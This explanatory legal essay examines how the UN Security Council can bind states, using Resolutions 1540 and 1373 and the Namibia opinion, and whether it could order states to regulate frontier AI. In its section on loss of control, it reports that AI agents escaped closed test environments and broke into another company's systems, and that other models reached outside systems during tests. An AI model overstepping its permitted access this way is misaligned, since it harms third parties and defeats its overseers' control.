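# Resolution 1540, the Ebola resolution and binding obligations on frontier AI

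## How the Security Council binds states, and what frontier AI is

The Security Council is the United Nations (UN) body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can impose sanctions, authorise the use of force and issue orders that all UN members have agreed in advance to obey. It has mostly used those powers against particular states or in particular conflicts, but two of its resolutions went beyond this. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. In Resolution 2177 (2014), it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security.

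On 23 September 2026 the Security Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the research organisation Security Council Report, cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The speakers' statements did not bind anyone. To create an obligation, the Council would have to adopt a resolution with the required vote and in binding language.

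### Who votes, and what counts as a veto

The Security Council has fifteen members. Under the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, five are permanent: China, France, Russia (in the seat of the former Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a resolution on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Taken literally, that would require all five permanent members to vote yes. South Africa once argued this before the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, claiming that the resolution requesting the Court's opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The Court rejected the argument in its *Advisory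 Opinion of 21 June 1971*, because Council members, especially the permanent ones, had for many years treated a voluntary abstention as no obstacle to a resolution. To veto a resolution, a permanent member must vote against it. Resolution 2504 of 2020 passed with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, which had happened only three times before, most recently in 1973, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on Council procedure.

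The five permanent members need the votes of at least four elected members to adopt a resolution, and any seven members can block a draft by withholding their votes. On procedural matters, any nine votes are enough and no member has a veto.

Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting only when the Council acts under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under a related clause on regional settlement. The rule does not extend to Chapter VII, which holds the Council's compulsory powers, so the United States or China could veto a Chapter VII order that would fall mainly on its own AI companies.

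### From a threat to an order

The Security Council's authority over states rests on two promises they made when they joined the UN. Under Article 24 of the Charter, members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Council decisions can therefore bind states that are not on the Council without any further signature, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it.

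Chapter VII begins with Article 39, under which the Council determines whether something threatens the peace or has already broken it, or whether a state has committed aggression. The Charter contains no definition of a threat to the peace, so the judgement is the Council's own. Having made a threat finding, the Council may recommend something or decide on measures, and the next three articles give it a range:

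- Article 40 covers provisional steps. The Council calls on the parties to do certain things so that the situation does not get worse while it considers what to do next.
- Article 41 covers measures without armed force. The examples in the text are cutting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations.
- Article 42 covers force by air, sea or land, if the Council considers that Article 41 measures would fail or have failed.

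The examples in Article 41 follow the words "may include", so the list is open. A duty to pass a law on AI testing is not on it, and it is disputed whether the Council may impose general duties of that sort on all states. The Council seldom says which article it is using. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing for the London institute Chatham House, note that Resolution 1540 follows this usual practice. They also explain that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, a resolution under Chapter VII permits force only if the Council expressly authorises it, often with the phrase "all necessary means".

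Chapter VII has a second advantage for anyone who wants the Council to regulate an industry. Article 2(7) of the Charter keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and rules for software companies look very much like such a matter, but the article makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Under Article 103, obligations under the Charter also prevail over those under any other international agreement. If the Council ordered all states to stop certain computer chip exports, a state that had promised its trading partners free trade in chips would still have to stop them.

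A government that thinks the Council has exceeded its powers has no obvious place to appeal. The International Court of Justice stated in 1971 that it has no power of judicial review over decisions of UN organs, although it considered South Africa's objections in its reasoning. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst say the question of court review is disputed, and conclude that states must treat a resolution as valid unless the Court rules otherwise.

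A threat finding alone does not oblige anyone to act. It allows the Council to adopt measures, but the Council may choose only to make recommendations. A state's obligations depend on the individual clauses of the resolution. Lawyers disagree about whether the Ebola finding was an Article 39 finding.

### Telling an order from an appeal

The same 1971 opinion, known as the Namibia opinion, is the leading authority on how to read those clauses. South Africa had governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a mandate from the League of Nations. The General Assembly terminated the mandate, but South Africa stayed. In Resolution 276 (1970), the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal and, in paragraph 5, called upon all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa inconsistent with that declaration. The Council then asked the International Court of Justice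 what legal consequences followed for states.

One argument before the Court was that the resolutions were written as exhortations and so created no duties. The Court's answer was that one must analyse the language carefully, and that the language is only part of the evidence. Whether the Council has used its power to bind is something to work out case by case, from four things:

1. the terms of the resolution;
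2. the discussions that led to it;
3. the articles of the Charter that the Council invoked;
4. any other circumstances that help to show the legal consequences.

The Court held that paragraph 5 was binding under this test, even though it opened with "calls upon". The Court read the resolution together with an earlier one in the series, which had recalled members' obligations under Article 25 and referred to securing "strict compliance" with them.

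The Court also held that Council decisions can bind states even when they are not enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Article 25 covers "the decisions of the Security Council" without restriction and sits outside Chapter VII, directly after Article 24. If it applied only to enforcement measures, it would be superfluous, because Articles 48 and 49 already make those binding. On the Court's view, then, the Council does not strictly need to find a threat to the peace before making a binding decision. For AI it would still be wise to do so, because the exception to Article 2(7)'s bar on UN intervention in domestic matters covers only Chapter VII measures.

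Suppose the Security Council adopted a clause reading "*Decides* that all states shall require developers of frontier AI models to report serious incidents to a national authority." A state that passed no law requiring this would break its promise under Article 25. If the clause instead began "*Calls upon* all states to require", the same state would ordinarily have only declined a request. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read a "calls upon" clause in Resolution 1540, on cooperation against trafficking, in this way. They conclude that it creates no obligation because it "is not in the language of a decision".

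Under the Namibia test, a lawyer could argue that even the softer clause binds if it stood in a resolution that found a threat to the peace and recalled Article 25, and if delegates had described it as compulsory before the vote. Conversely, a clause with a binding verb can require very little. "*Decides* that all states shall consider the merits of reporting rules" is formally an order, but a state could satisfy it by holding one meeting. In practice, drafters who want an obligation write "decides" and name Chapter VII, so when a resolution does neither, it is reasonable to assume at first that its drafters did not want one.

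A binding Council decision applies to every UN member state. The Court said explicitly that this includes Council members that voted against it. Only elected members can be outvoted in this way, because a permanent member's negative vote would have defeated the draft. A permanent member that abstained must also comply.

### Why a company is reached only through national law

States make the promises in Articles 24 and 25 and bear the resulting duties. Companies such as OpenAI are not members of the United Nations, so if the Council adopted the binding version of the invented clause, developers would not immediately have to report anything. Each government would first have to enact a law or use an existing one, name an authority to receive the reports, and penalise companies that failed to report. A state that did none of this would breach the Charter, but the companies on its territory would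 have no new duty to report.

Resolution 1540 works in this indirect way, and it reaches further into business than its reputation as a counter-terrorism measure suggests. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that its definition of a non-state actor includes "ordinary" commercial enterprises, such as a firm that transports chemical weapons without the necessary government authorisation. The duty to set up domestic controls is broader still, covering weapons and related materials whether they are held by a state, an industry or a terrorist group.

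Article 48 of the Charter lets the Council decide whether all members must carry out a decision or only some of them. The Council could in principle direct an order at the few states where companies train the most capable models. Those states would include the United States and China, though, and either could veto the order.

### Frontier AI and three dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions in biology and draft a contract, unlike a program built only to forecast the weather. A model consists of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models that anyone can download. A system combines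 a model with other components, such as the tools that let an AI agent browse the web, run code and pursue a task over many steps.

The words "at a given time" would give a legal drafter trouble. A model leaves the frontier when a better one appears, but it keeps its abilities, so a model that could help make a weapon last year still can. A binding text would need either a fixed threshold, which would soon be out of date, or a body with the authority to change it. No such measure was available in September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident.

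Bengio told the Council about three threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Misuse means using AI to do serious harm. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave developing biological weapons as an example, and Xinhua reports that he proposed a narrow agreement against this that all countries could support. Cyberattacks also count as misuse when a person directs them.

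Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or operators and they cannot reliably stop it. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) mentions forecasts that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control. Smaller failures had already happened. In July 2026, Stanciuc reports, OpenAI's agents escaped from closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during similar tests. These episodes fall short of the full definition because they ended, but they make the first two dangers harder to separate, since Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack that no human attacker had ordered.

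The third danger is that AI gives a few companies or governments power over everyone else. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the biggest risk is an "asymmetry of powerful AI", both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and the rest. His remedy, as Xinhua reports it, is wider use of open-source tools. That is hard to reconcile with preventing misuse, because a developer who has published a model's weights cannot take them back from the people who downloaded them. But a resolution that restricted access to powerful models for fear of bioweapons could strengthen the companies that already have such models. A resolution to regulate frontier AI could therefore require quite different things, depending on which danger the Council has in mind.

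None of the three closely resembles an armed invasion, but the Charter lets the Council call almost anything a threat to the peace if nine members agree and no permanent member vetoes. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* lists as one of the Council's gaps that AI's implications for threat findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped", and judges that the permanent members lack the consensus even to create a dedicated AI body. Even a valid order would bind developers only through the national laws of nearly two hundred states. Could the Council oblige all states to regulate frontier AI, and would doing so have any effect?

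## Resolution 1540: how it was negotiated and what it requires

### A gap in the treaties

By 2003 three treaties dealt with weapons of mass destruction: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The NPT did not bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined it. Governments had drafted all three treaties mainly to stop weapons spreading from state to state, as Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, an appendix to the 2007 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The chemical convention requires its members, in some detail, to pass laws against individuals who acquire or use chemical weapons. The biological convention has a less detailed clause to similar effect, and the NPT has nothing comparable.

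The Aum Shinrikyo sect had attacked Tokyo with nerve agent in 1995, but Ahlström dates the change in diplomacy to the attacks of 11 September 2001. At first governments worried about terrorists as buyers. In 2003 a private network led by the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan was exposed as a supplier of sensitive nuclear technology, which showed that non-state actors could also be sellers. Attempts to amend the treaties risked getting stuck in long negotiations. The informal groups in which supplier states coordinate export controls changed their guidelines quickly, but they had few members.

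In a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, US President George W. Bush asked the Security Council to fill the gap with a resolution calling on all UN members to make proliferation a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials on their own territory.

### Bargaining among the permanent members

US officials took nearly three months to write a draft, according to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*. They needed another three months to persuade the other four permanent members, and one more to persuade the ten elected members.

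China was reportedly the hardest to persuade, and its main objection concerned the interception of ships. In May 2003 Bush had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a loose coalition that set out to intercept dangerous arms shipments at sea, in the air and on land. On the high seas, however, a navy has little right to seize cargo from another country's ship. In 2002 Spanish forces had boarded the *So San* and found North Korean missiles, but then had to let the ship sail on to Yemen. Ahlström reports that the United States wanted the Council to grant the missing authority in a binding resolution. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Circulates Draft UN Resolution to Prevent Proliferation* describes an early American draft that asked UN members to help carry out efforts such as the Initiative.

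China doubted that such interceptions were legal. The United States had removed the word "interdiction" by the time it submitted its text to the full Council on 24 March 2004, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN* reported. That day a journalist asked the US ambassador, John Negroponte, whether Washington had dropped the word to get China's agreement. Negroponte did not answer and asked if there were any other questions, according to the transcript in the Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004). A month later, China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, said that the reference to interdiction had been removed at China's request, as the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) shows.

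The sponsors kept a paragraph calling upon states to take "cooperative action" against trafficking. Arms Control Today interpreted this as the same concept in vaguer words. Ahlström's reading seems better: the clause only requests action, and only action that international law already allows, so it gave navies no new powers.

### What changed in the last month

The Acronym Institute also published the full March draft, so readers can see what changes the elected members and other states obtained in the five weeks before the vote.

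| Subject | Draft of 24 March | Text adopted on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Support for non-state actors | Council "calls upon" states to refrain | Council "decides" that states shall refrain |
| Laws against non-state actors | States shall adopt and enforce them | The same, "in accordance with their national procedures" |
| Disarmament | No mention | Two mentions in the preamble |
| Existing weapons treaties | Important for all states to adopt and implement | Important for states already party to implement |
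| Past events | No mention | Preamble speaks of a response "henceforth" |
| Life of the Committee | Six months at most | Two years at most |
| First national reports | Within 90 days, on implementation | Within six months, on steps taken or intended |

Most of these edits made the text easier to vote for, but the first made it stricter. Under the March draft, the Council would only have asked governments not to help terrorists obtain nuclear weapons.

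Germany and many other states wanted the resolution to include disarmament, arguing that terrorists cannot steal weapons that states have destroyed. Britain replied that extra subjects risked deadlock, and Spain said they would dilute the text. The sponsors settled on mentioning disarmament in the preamble, where it creates no obligation. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Germany, Chile and Algeria said after the vote that they regretted that disarmament did not feature more strongly.

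The sponsors had already included the assurance that existing treaties stand in the March draft, so it was not a concession. Pakistan wanted more, because it feared that the resolution would be used to press it to join the NPT. It had nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state, and it had no intention of joining. The sponsors therefore reworded three passages to refer only to treaties a state has already joined. At Pakistan's request, they also inserted "henceforth", which its ambassador, Munir Akram, took to mean that the resolution would not apply to past events. Arms Control Today links this request to the Khan affair, over which Pakistan did not want to face punishment or fresh demands.

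The resolution set up the Committee for "no longer than two years", a term that satisfied governments that wanted opposite things. Canada thought six months would impose impractical deadlines, the European Union wanted two years, and Algeria wanted an expiry date. Akram, who had called the Committee unnecessary, welcomed the wording as proof of its limited role, while Germany welcomed it because it gave the follow-up some strength. The Council has since renewed the Committee repeatedly.

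US officials wanted a vote before the end of April because Germany held the Council's rotating presidency that month and Pakistan was due to take over in May. The sponsors revised the text three times, and Pakistan was the last member to agree to it, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's *UN asks states to restrict WMDs* (2004). On 28 April all fifteen members voted in favour. Seven of them had sponsored the draft: France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was the only permanent member that did not sponsor it.

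### The objections

The public debate on 22 April, six days before the vote, is the fullest record of what other governments thought. Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland had requested it, and more than a quarter of the UN's 191 members asked to speak. The speakers disagreed about whether the fifteen governments on the Security Council could write law for all the others, though hardly any denied that terrorists might acquire these weapons.

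Akram made the most detailed case against the draft. He argued that existing treaties already prescribed most of the necessary laws, and that states could improve them by negotiating as equals. He considered the Council the wrong body to oversee non-proliferation because its five veto-holding members keep nuclear weapons. He also argued that the threat might be real but was not imminent, so it was not a threat to the peace under Article 39. Finally, he mentioned informal papers in circulation which implied that the Committee might ask states why they had not joined the NPT.

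States with no arsenal to protect and no smuggling scandal made legal arguments similar to Pakistan's, which might otherwise be discounted because Pakistan had both. Indonesia held that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Namibia wanted the subject moved to the General Assembly, according to the record of the afternoon session, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004). In the same session, Nepal warned the Council against acting as a world legislature, administration and court "rolled into one". Mexico worried about the precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda".

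India's position was more mixed. It had sponsored General Assembly resolutions on keeping such weapons from terrorists, and it accepted that time was short. But its representative objected that the Council was both defining the rules and supervising them, and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" India also disliked the export controls, which in its experience had often denied technology to countries that kept to the rules. It said it would not accept norms prescribed from outside on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. India was not on the Council in 2004, so it had no vote, although the resolution would bind it as much as any member.

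The supporters' main answer was that the Council could act faster than states could negotiate a treaty. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal, but said that negotiations could take years. Several governments accepted this argument on the understanding that the Council's action was exceptional. Switzerland wanted states to regard the resolution as provisional, New Zealand called it a stopgap, and Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement of mostly developing countries, hoped for a negotiated treaty later. Algeria asked unsuccessfully for a call to conclude one soon.

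The other dispute was over Chapter VII. Brazil, Algeria and Jordan argued that the Council did not need it, because Article 25 already obliges members to carry out Council decisions. The International Court of Justice had read the Charter the same way in its Namibia opinion. Brazil would accept Chapter VII for the first three paragraphs only, but the sponsors insisted on it for the whole text. Spain said that invoking it would leave no doubt that the resolution was binding and would send a strong political message.

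Many delegations feared that the resolution would be used to justify military force. The United States had invaded Iraq thirteen months earlier over alleged weapons of mass destruction, and Cuba told the Council that some power might treat the resolution as advance permission to use force. Britain replied that the resolution authorised no enforcement and that the Council would have to take a new decision before any could happen. But in March a spokesman at the US mission had told Arms Control Today that a government which failed to comply might face the threat of sanctions or military force, and after the vote another US official called the resolution "the toughest mandate" the UN can give. Britain was legally right, since no clause authorises force or sanctions and the Council says only that it may take further decisions.

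Council members voted unanimously for the resolution but disagreed about whether it was legislation. Akram, explaining Pakistan's vote in favour, said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" and that the sponsors had given assurances on the point. Spain's ambassador said at the same meeting that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community". Scholars have disputed the lawfulness of such resolutions ever since.

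### The twelve paragraphs

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) opens by affirming that the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and of the systems that carry them, "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The wording covers proliferation by states as well as by terrorists, and names no country or incident. Twelve operative paragraphs follow, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

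In paragraph 1 the Council decides that states shall give no support of any form to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use such weapons. Ahlström takes this to include money, goods and technology as well as finished weapons. Paragraph 1 requires only restraint, but paragraph 2 requires states to act. Every state must, in accordance with its national procedures, adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, and from attempting, assisting or financing them. Because the resolution requires "laws", parliament has to be involved in most countries. Brazil had asked the sponsors to respect the independence of national congresses. The reference to national procedures partly meets this request by letting parliaments choose how to legislate, though they are still required to do so.

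Paragraph 3 is the longest and most expensive. States must set up domestic controls over the weapons and over related materials, whoever holds them. This involves four kinds of measure:

- accounting for such items and keeping them secure in production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection;
- border controls and policing against smuggling and illegal brokering;
- controls on exports, transit, trans-shipment (moving cargo from one ship to another on its way) and re-export, on the financing and transport of such trade, and on the final user of the goods, with criminal or civil penalties for violations.

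Ahlström remarks that many developing countries could find these demands totally unrealistic for lack of resources.

Paragraph 4 creates the 1540 Committee, made up of all Council members, to report on how states carry out the resolution. The paragraph begins with "decides", but its clause on national reports begins with "calls upon", which leaves it unclear whether states must submit them. The WTO secretariat's chapter *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls* says all members are required to present a first report. The US ambassador at the vote said only that states "are also asked" to submit one. The ambassador's description is more accurate on the wording alone, though a lawyer could argue under the Namibia test that a request inside a binding paragraph carries more weight than usual.

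Paragraph 5 gives the assurance about treaties by barring any interpretation of the resolution that would conflict with the three weapons treaties or change the role of two agencies, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and, for nuclear material, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Without this clause, Article 103 of the Charter would have made the resolution prevail over any treaty it conflicted with.

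The sponsors had grouped these five paragraphs together at Pakistan's request, and Akram told the Council that only they were legally binding. Even that count may overstate the burden on governments, because only the first three paragraphs impose duties to do or not do something. The fourth mainly sets up a committee, and the fifth is a rule of interpretation.

The remaining paragraphs contain requests and statements of intent:

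- Paragraph 6 calls upon states to draw up national lists of controlled goods "when necessary".
- Paragraph 7 invites states that can help others with laws, experience or money to do so when asked.
- Paragraph 8 calls upon states to promote and strengthen the treaties they have joined, to adopt the national rules those treaties need, to cooperate through the international agencies, and to inform industry and the public of their obligations.
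- Paragraph 9 calls for dialogue on non-proliferation.
- Paragraph 10 is what survived of the clause on interdiction.
- Paragraph 11 records the Council's intention to monitor the resolution closely and take further decisions if required.
- Paragraph 12 keeps the matter on the Council's agenda. It begins with "decides", but it asks nothing of states.

### Definitions, and the word "appropriate"

A footnote defines three terms "for the purpose of this resolution only". Any person or "entity" counts as a non-State actor if it carries out the activity in question without a state's lawful authority. The definition therefore depends on authorisation, not motive, and Ahlström points out that it covers a network selling for profit as well as a terrorist group. It also covers a company that ships a toxic chemical without the required licence, and a state laboratory's employee who sells samples privately.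 A scientist who exports weapons technology on a government's lawful orders falls outside the definition, which leaves a gap. India had warned in the debate that states must not escape responsibility by blaming private enterprise.

The resolution defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that could be used for these weapons and are covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or national control lists. Ahlström objects that the Council did not specify which treaties and arrangements it meant, or whose national list counts. The "arrangements" are presumably the informal groups of supplier states, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Akram had told the Council in April that nobody could automatically impose these groups' lists on outsiders. The WTO notes that neither the resolution nor the Committee prescribes any list, and each state adopts the one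 it considers appropriate. The duty is therefore partly circular, since a state must control the materials on a list that it chooses itself.

The third definition, "means of delivery", covers missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry such weapons. Iran complained that this left out fighter aircraft.

The adjective "appropriate" has the same effect throughout paragraphs 2 and 3. Laws, protection, border controls and export controls must all be "appropriate" and "effective", but the Council set no criteria for either. When Arms Control Today asked in March how compliance would be judged, the spokesman at the US mission said that no standards existed yet. France defended the approach, saying that the Council sets the goals and each state chooses its own penalties, regulations and practical measures. Two states could therefore both comply in good faith even if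 one had long prison sentences and a control list of several hundred pages while the other had fines and a short list. At a minimum, a state must have a law and apply it. A government without one has plainly not complied, and a government that never applies its law has failed to "enforce" it.

South Africa predicted that the missing list would lead to conflicting interpretations and many different national lists. But the vagueness probably also helped the resolution pass unanimously. According to Akram, Pakistan accepted the text partly because it did not prescribe specific legislation.

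### What a port state had to enact

The Philippine ambassador opened the April debate by observing that a country with no such weapons, and so nothing to proliferate, would have the same obligations as the countries that make them. Suppose a small coastal state has no weapons programme or nuclear reactor and has joined all three treaties. Its economy depends on a large container port, where most cargo is only transferred between ships. Before 2004, its customs officers inspected only imports, because those were what they taxed.

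Paragraph 1 requires little of this state beyond making sure that no public bank or state-owned shipping line helps a non-State actor seeking the weapons. Paragraph 2 requires a statute that forbids anyone without lawful authority to make, hold, move or use the weapons. The statute must also cover the shipping agent who arranges the transport and the banker who finances it. The state's existing laws may not be enough. Ahlström reports that the 1540 Committee later took the view that export-control legislation does not by itself satisfy paragraph 2. The Committee also warned that laws against terrorist groups are too narrow, because the definition of a non-State actor covers everyone who acts without lawful authority.

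In 2006 the Committee described the requirement in paragraph 3 as direct and binding on all states, because a territory without controls could become a route for smugglers. It did not accept the argument, which this government might make, that the paragraph hardly applies to a state with nothing to guard. The duty to account for and secure materials also extends to storage and transport, so it covers a container waiting at a port. South Africa pointed out in the debate that hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics may hold dual-use materials, and this state will have some of these institutions.

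The larger change comes at the docks. Say a container of corrosion-resistant valves, usable in a fertiliser plant or in the production of nerve agent, arrives from one country and is due to leave the next morning for a trading company in another. The state now needs:

1. a rule that brings goods in transit, and not just imports and exports, under its control;
2. some way of telling which goods are sensitive, normally a list;
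3. an authority that can approve or refuse the onward shipment and ask who will finally use the valves;
4. customs officers with the legal power to open the container and hold it;
5. controls on firms that finance or carry such cargo, and penalties for those that break the rules.

A port state can still decide how strict to be. It could require a licence for every listed item in transit, or only when officials have grounds for suspicion. It could copy a supplier group's list or write a shorter one. Singapore, one such state, had brought a strategic goods law into force in January 2003, and told the Council that in the same year it had intercepted several shipments of items usable for chemical weapons or missiles.

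The Council also asked each state to report by 28 October 2004. The report could list plans as well as completed laws. States could request help drafting laws, but no other government had to provide it. The resolution did not require states to let foreign navies board ships flying their flags.

Even with all this in place, the valves might get through. South Africa's ambassador told the Council that nobody is likely to apply for a licence to supply a known terrorist organisation, and that the application will come from a front company instead. A port official can refuse it only with information about the real buyer. Another country's intelligence service often holds that information, and the resolution does not expressly oblige that country to share it.

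## Whether the Council may make general law for all states

Legal writers were already calling some Security Council resolutions legislation in the 1990s. Governments first used the word for Resolution 1373 on terrorism, adopted in 2001, and several protested about such law-making when Resolution 1540 followed. The dispute mixes the question of whether the Council has the authority to legislate with the question of whether it is appropriate for it to do so. Ezra separates the two in the journal *International Law Studies*.

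### What changed in 2001

In the 1990s the Council did many things that the Charter's drafters had probably not imagined. It administered territories, drew a border, decided on compensation and set up courts to try individuals for war crimes. But Marschik (2005) argues in *The Security Council as World Legislator* that each of these measures was linked to a conflict in a particular place. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that even the war crimes tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda responded to specific threats.

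The best-known defence of the newer practice is Talmon (2005), *A Biztonsági Tanács mint világtörvényhozás*, the Hungarian edition of an article from the *American Journal of International Law*. Talmon defines Council legislation as imposing duties that are general and abstract, apply to an indefinite number of cases, and usually have no time limit. Two orders to freeze funds show how such duties differ from narrower ones. In Resolution 1390 (2002), the Council told all states to freeze the funds of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida, the Taliban and their associates, an order that loses its purpose once those groups are gone. Resolution 1373 used the same terms for anyone who commits or facilitates terrorist acts, so nobody can say when that order will lose its purpose.

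The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It ordered every state to:

- make it a crime for its nationals, or anyone on its territory, to provide or collect funds for terrorist acts;
- freeze without delay the assets of people who commit, attempt or facilitate such acts;
- refrain from supporting terrorists itself;
- bring to justice those who finance, plan or carry out terrorist acts, and treat these acts as serious crimes in its own law.

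Several of the rules in Resolution 1373 are almost identical to provisions of the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which the General Assembly had adopted in December 1999. Talmon reports that only four states were parties to the convention in September 2001 and that it was far from entering into force. The Council imposed the duties it borrowed on all UN members but only called upon them to join the convention itself. Talmon defends this choice, arguing that the Council may impose particular treaty duties but should not, as a rule, impose a whole treaty, because treaties also contain technical and administrative clauses that are not needed to maintain peace.

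But the Council left out the convention's definitions. Governments had never agreed on what terrorism is, so each state could use the definition in its own law. Syria used the definition in an Arab convention, which excludes armed struggle against foreign occupation. On Syria's reading, that exclusion covered the violence of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. A state carrying out the same resolution under the financing convention's definition had to treat that violence as terrorism.

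Talmon also counts Resolutions 1422 (2002) and 1487 (2003) as legislation. In both, the Council asked the International Criminal Court not to prosecute personnel on UN operations who came from states outside the Court's founding treaty. Each request lasted only twelve months, so it lacked the open-ended duration that makes Resolutions 1373 and 1540 so contentious. Hou (2023) uses a still wider category that includes resolutions against migrant smuggling. Under a stricter definition, legislation must impose general duties on all states with no fixed end, and only Resolutions 1373 and 1540 had met it by 2004.

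### Consent, representation and the veto

The basic objection is that states make international law by agreeing to it, either by negotiating treaties and deciding whether to join them or by developing customs over time. Under the Charter, the General Assembly is meant to encourage the development of international law, and even it can only make recommendations. On this view the Council is more like a police force, which may order whatever is necessary to deal with a particular danger but may not write general rules.

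Matthew Happold, an early critic of Resolution 1373, called the Council's role "essentially reactive". In *Taking Stock*, Musmeci (2023) agrees with him and with the Italian jurist Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, who argued that the Council may set aside states' rights in a given case to enforce peace, but may not make law.

A second objection is that fifteen governments make law for all the others, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Talmon replies that this objection is valid but applies to everything the Council does. It would be strange, he says, if authorising a war needed less democratic legitimacy than ordering states to stop the financing of terrorism. That is a fair answer about adoption, but it doesn't address repeal. An authorisation of force ends with the war, while a general law stays in place until the Council removes it, and any permanent member can veto its removal. A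 rule could therefore remain in force after fourteen of the fifteen members had stopped supporting it. Talmon accepts that even a later treaty meant to replace a legislative resolution would need the Council to repeal the resolution or approve the treaty. Until it did, the duties under the resolution would prevail under Article 103.

General law made by the Council may also burden states unequally. Under Resolution 1540 the permanent members have the same formal duties as other states, and they have large nuclear and chemical industries to control. Their own nuclear arsenals are unaffected, however, because the prohibition covers only non-state actors. Resolutions 1422 and 1487 were more plainly unequal. China, Russia and the United States had not joined the International Criminal Court, so the exemption protected their personnel, while other states had to refrain from any action inconsistent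 with it. Only twelve Council members voted to renew the request in 2003.

### The text of the Charter and the Tadić ruling

The Charter's text gives little support to critics who say that the Council may act only on specific situations, since Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace". Ahlström observes that this limit comes from the Council's past practice, not from the Charter's wording, and he doubts that Resolution 1540 exceeds the Council's powers simply because it addresses a general danger.

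Talmon also argues from practice, since lawyers interpret a treaty partly by how its members have since applied it. UN members had long accepted wider readings of Article 39. In January 1992 the heads of state and government of the Council's members declared that instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields could threaten peace, and that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to peace. The General Assembly, where every member votes, has also described general phenomena such as the use of mercenaries as threats. Talmon expected that piracy, drug trafficking and global epidemics might also come to be treated as threats, but he requires a reasonable connection between the phenomenon and the use of force.

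Both sides rely on a 1995 ruling by the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial there, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The appeals judges rejected the argument. They held that a threat to the peace is more of a political concept than a legal one, that the measures named in Article 41 are only examples, and that the Council has wide discretion to choose others as long as they do not involve force. But they also held that the Council is not above the law, and that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense of a body with formal power to make laws that directly bind the subjects of international law.

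Ahlström cites the ruling as approval for general obligations, but this seems to read too much into it. The judges were considering a court for one war and did not have to decide whether the Council could order every state to rewrite its criminal code. Their reasoning about Article 41 does make general duties easier to defend. The ruling also did not settle who may check the Council. Two years later, trial judges at the sister tribunal for Rwanda held that courts cannot review the Council's assessment of a threat.

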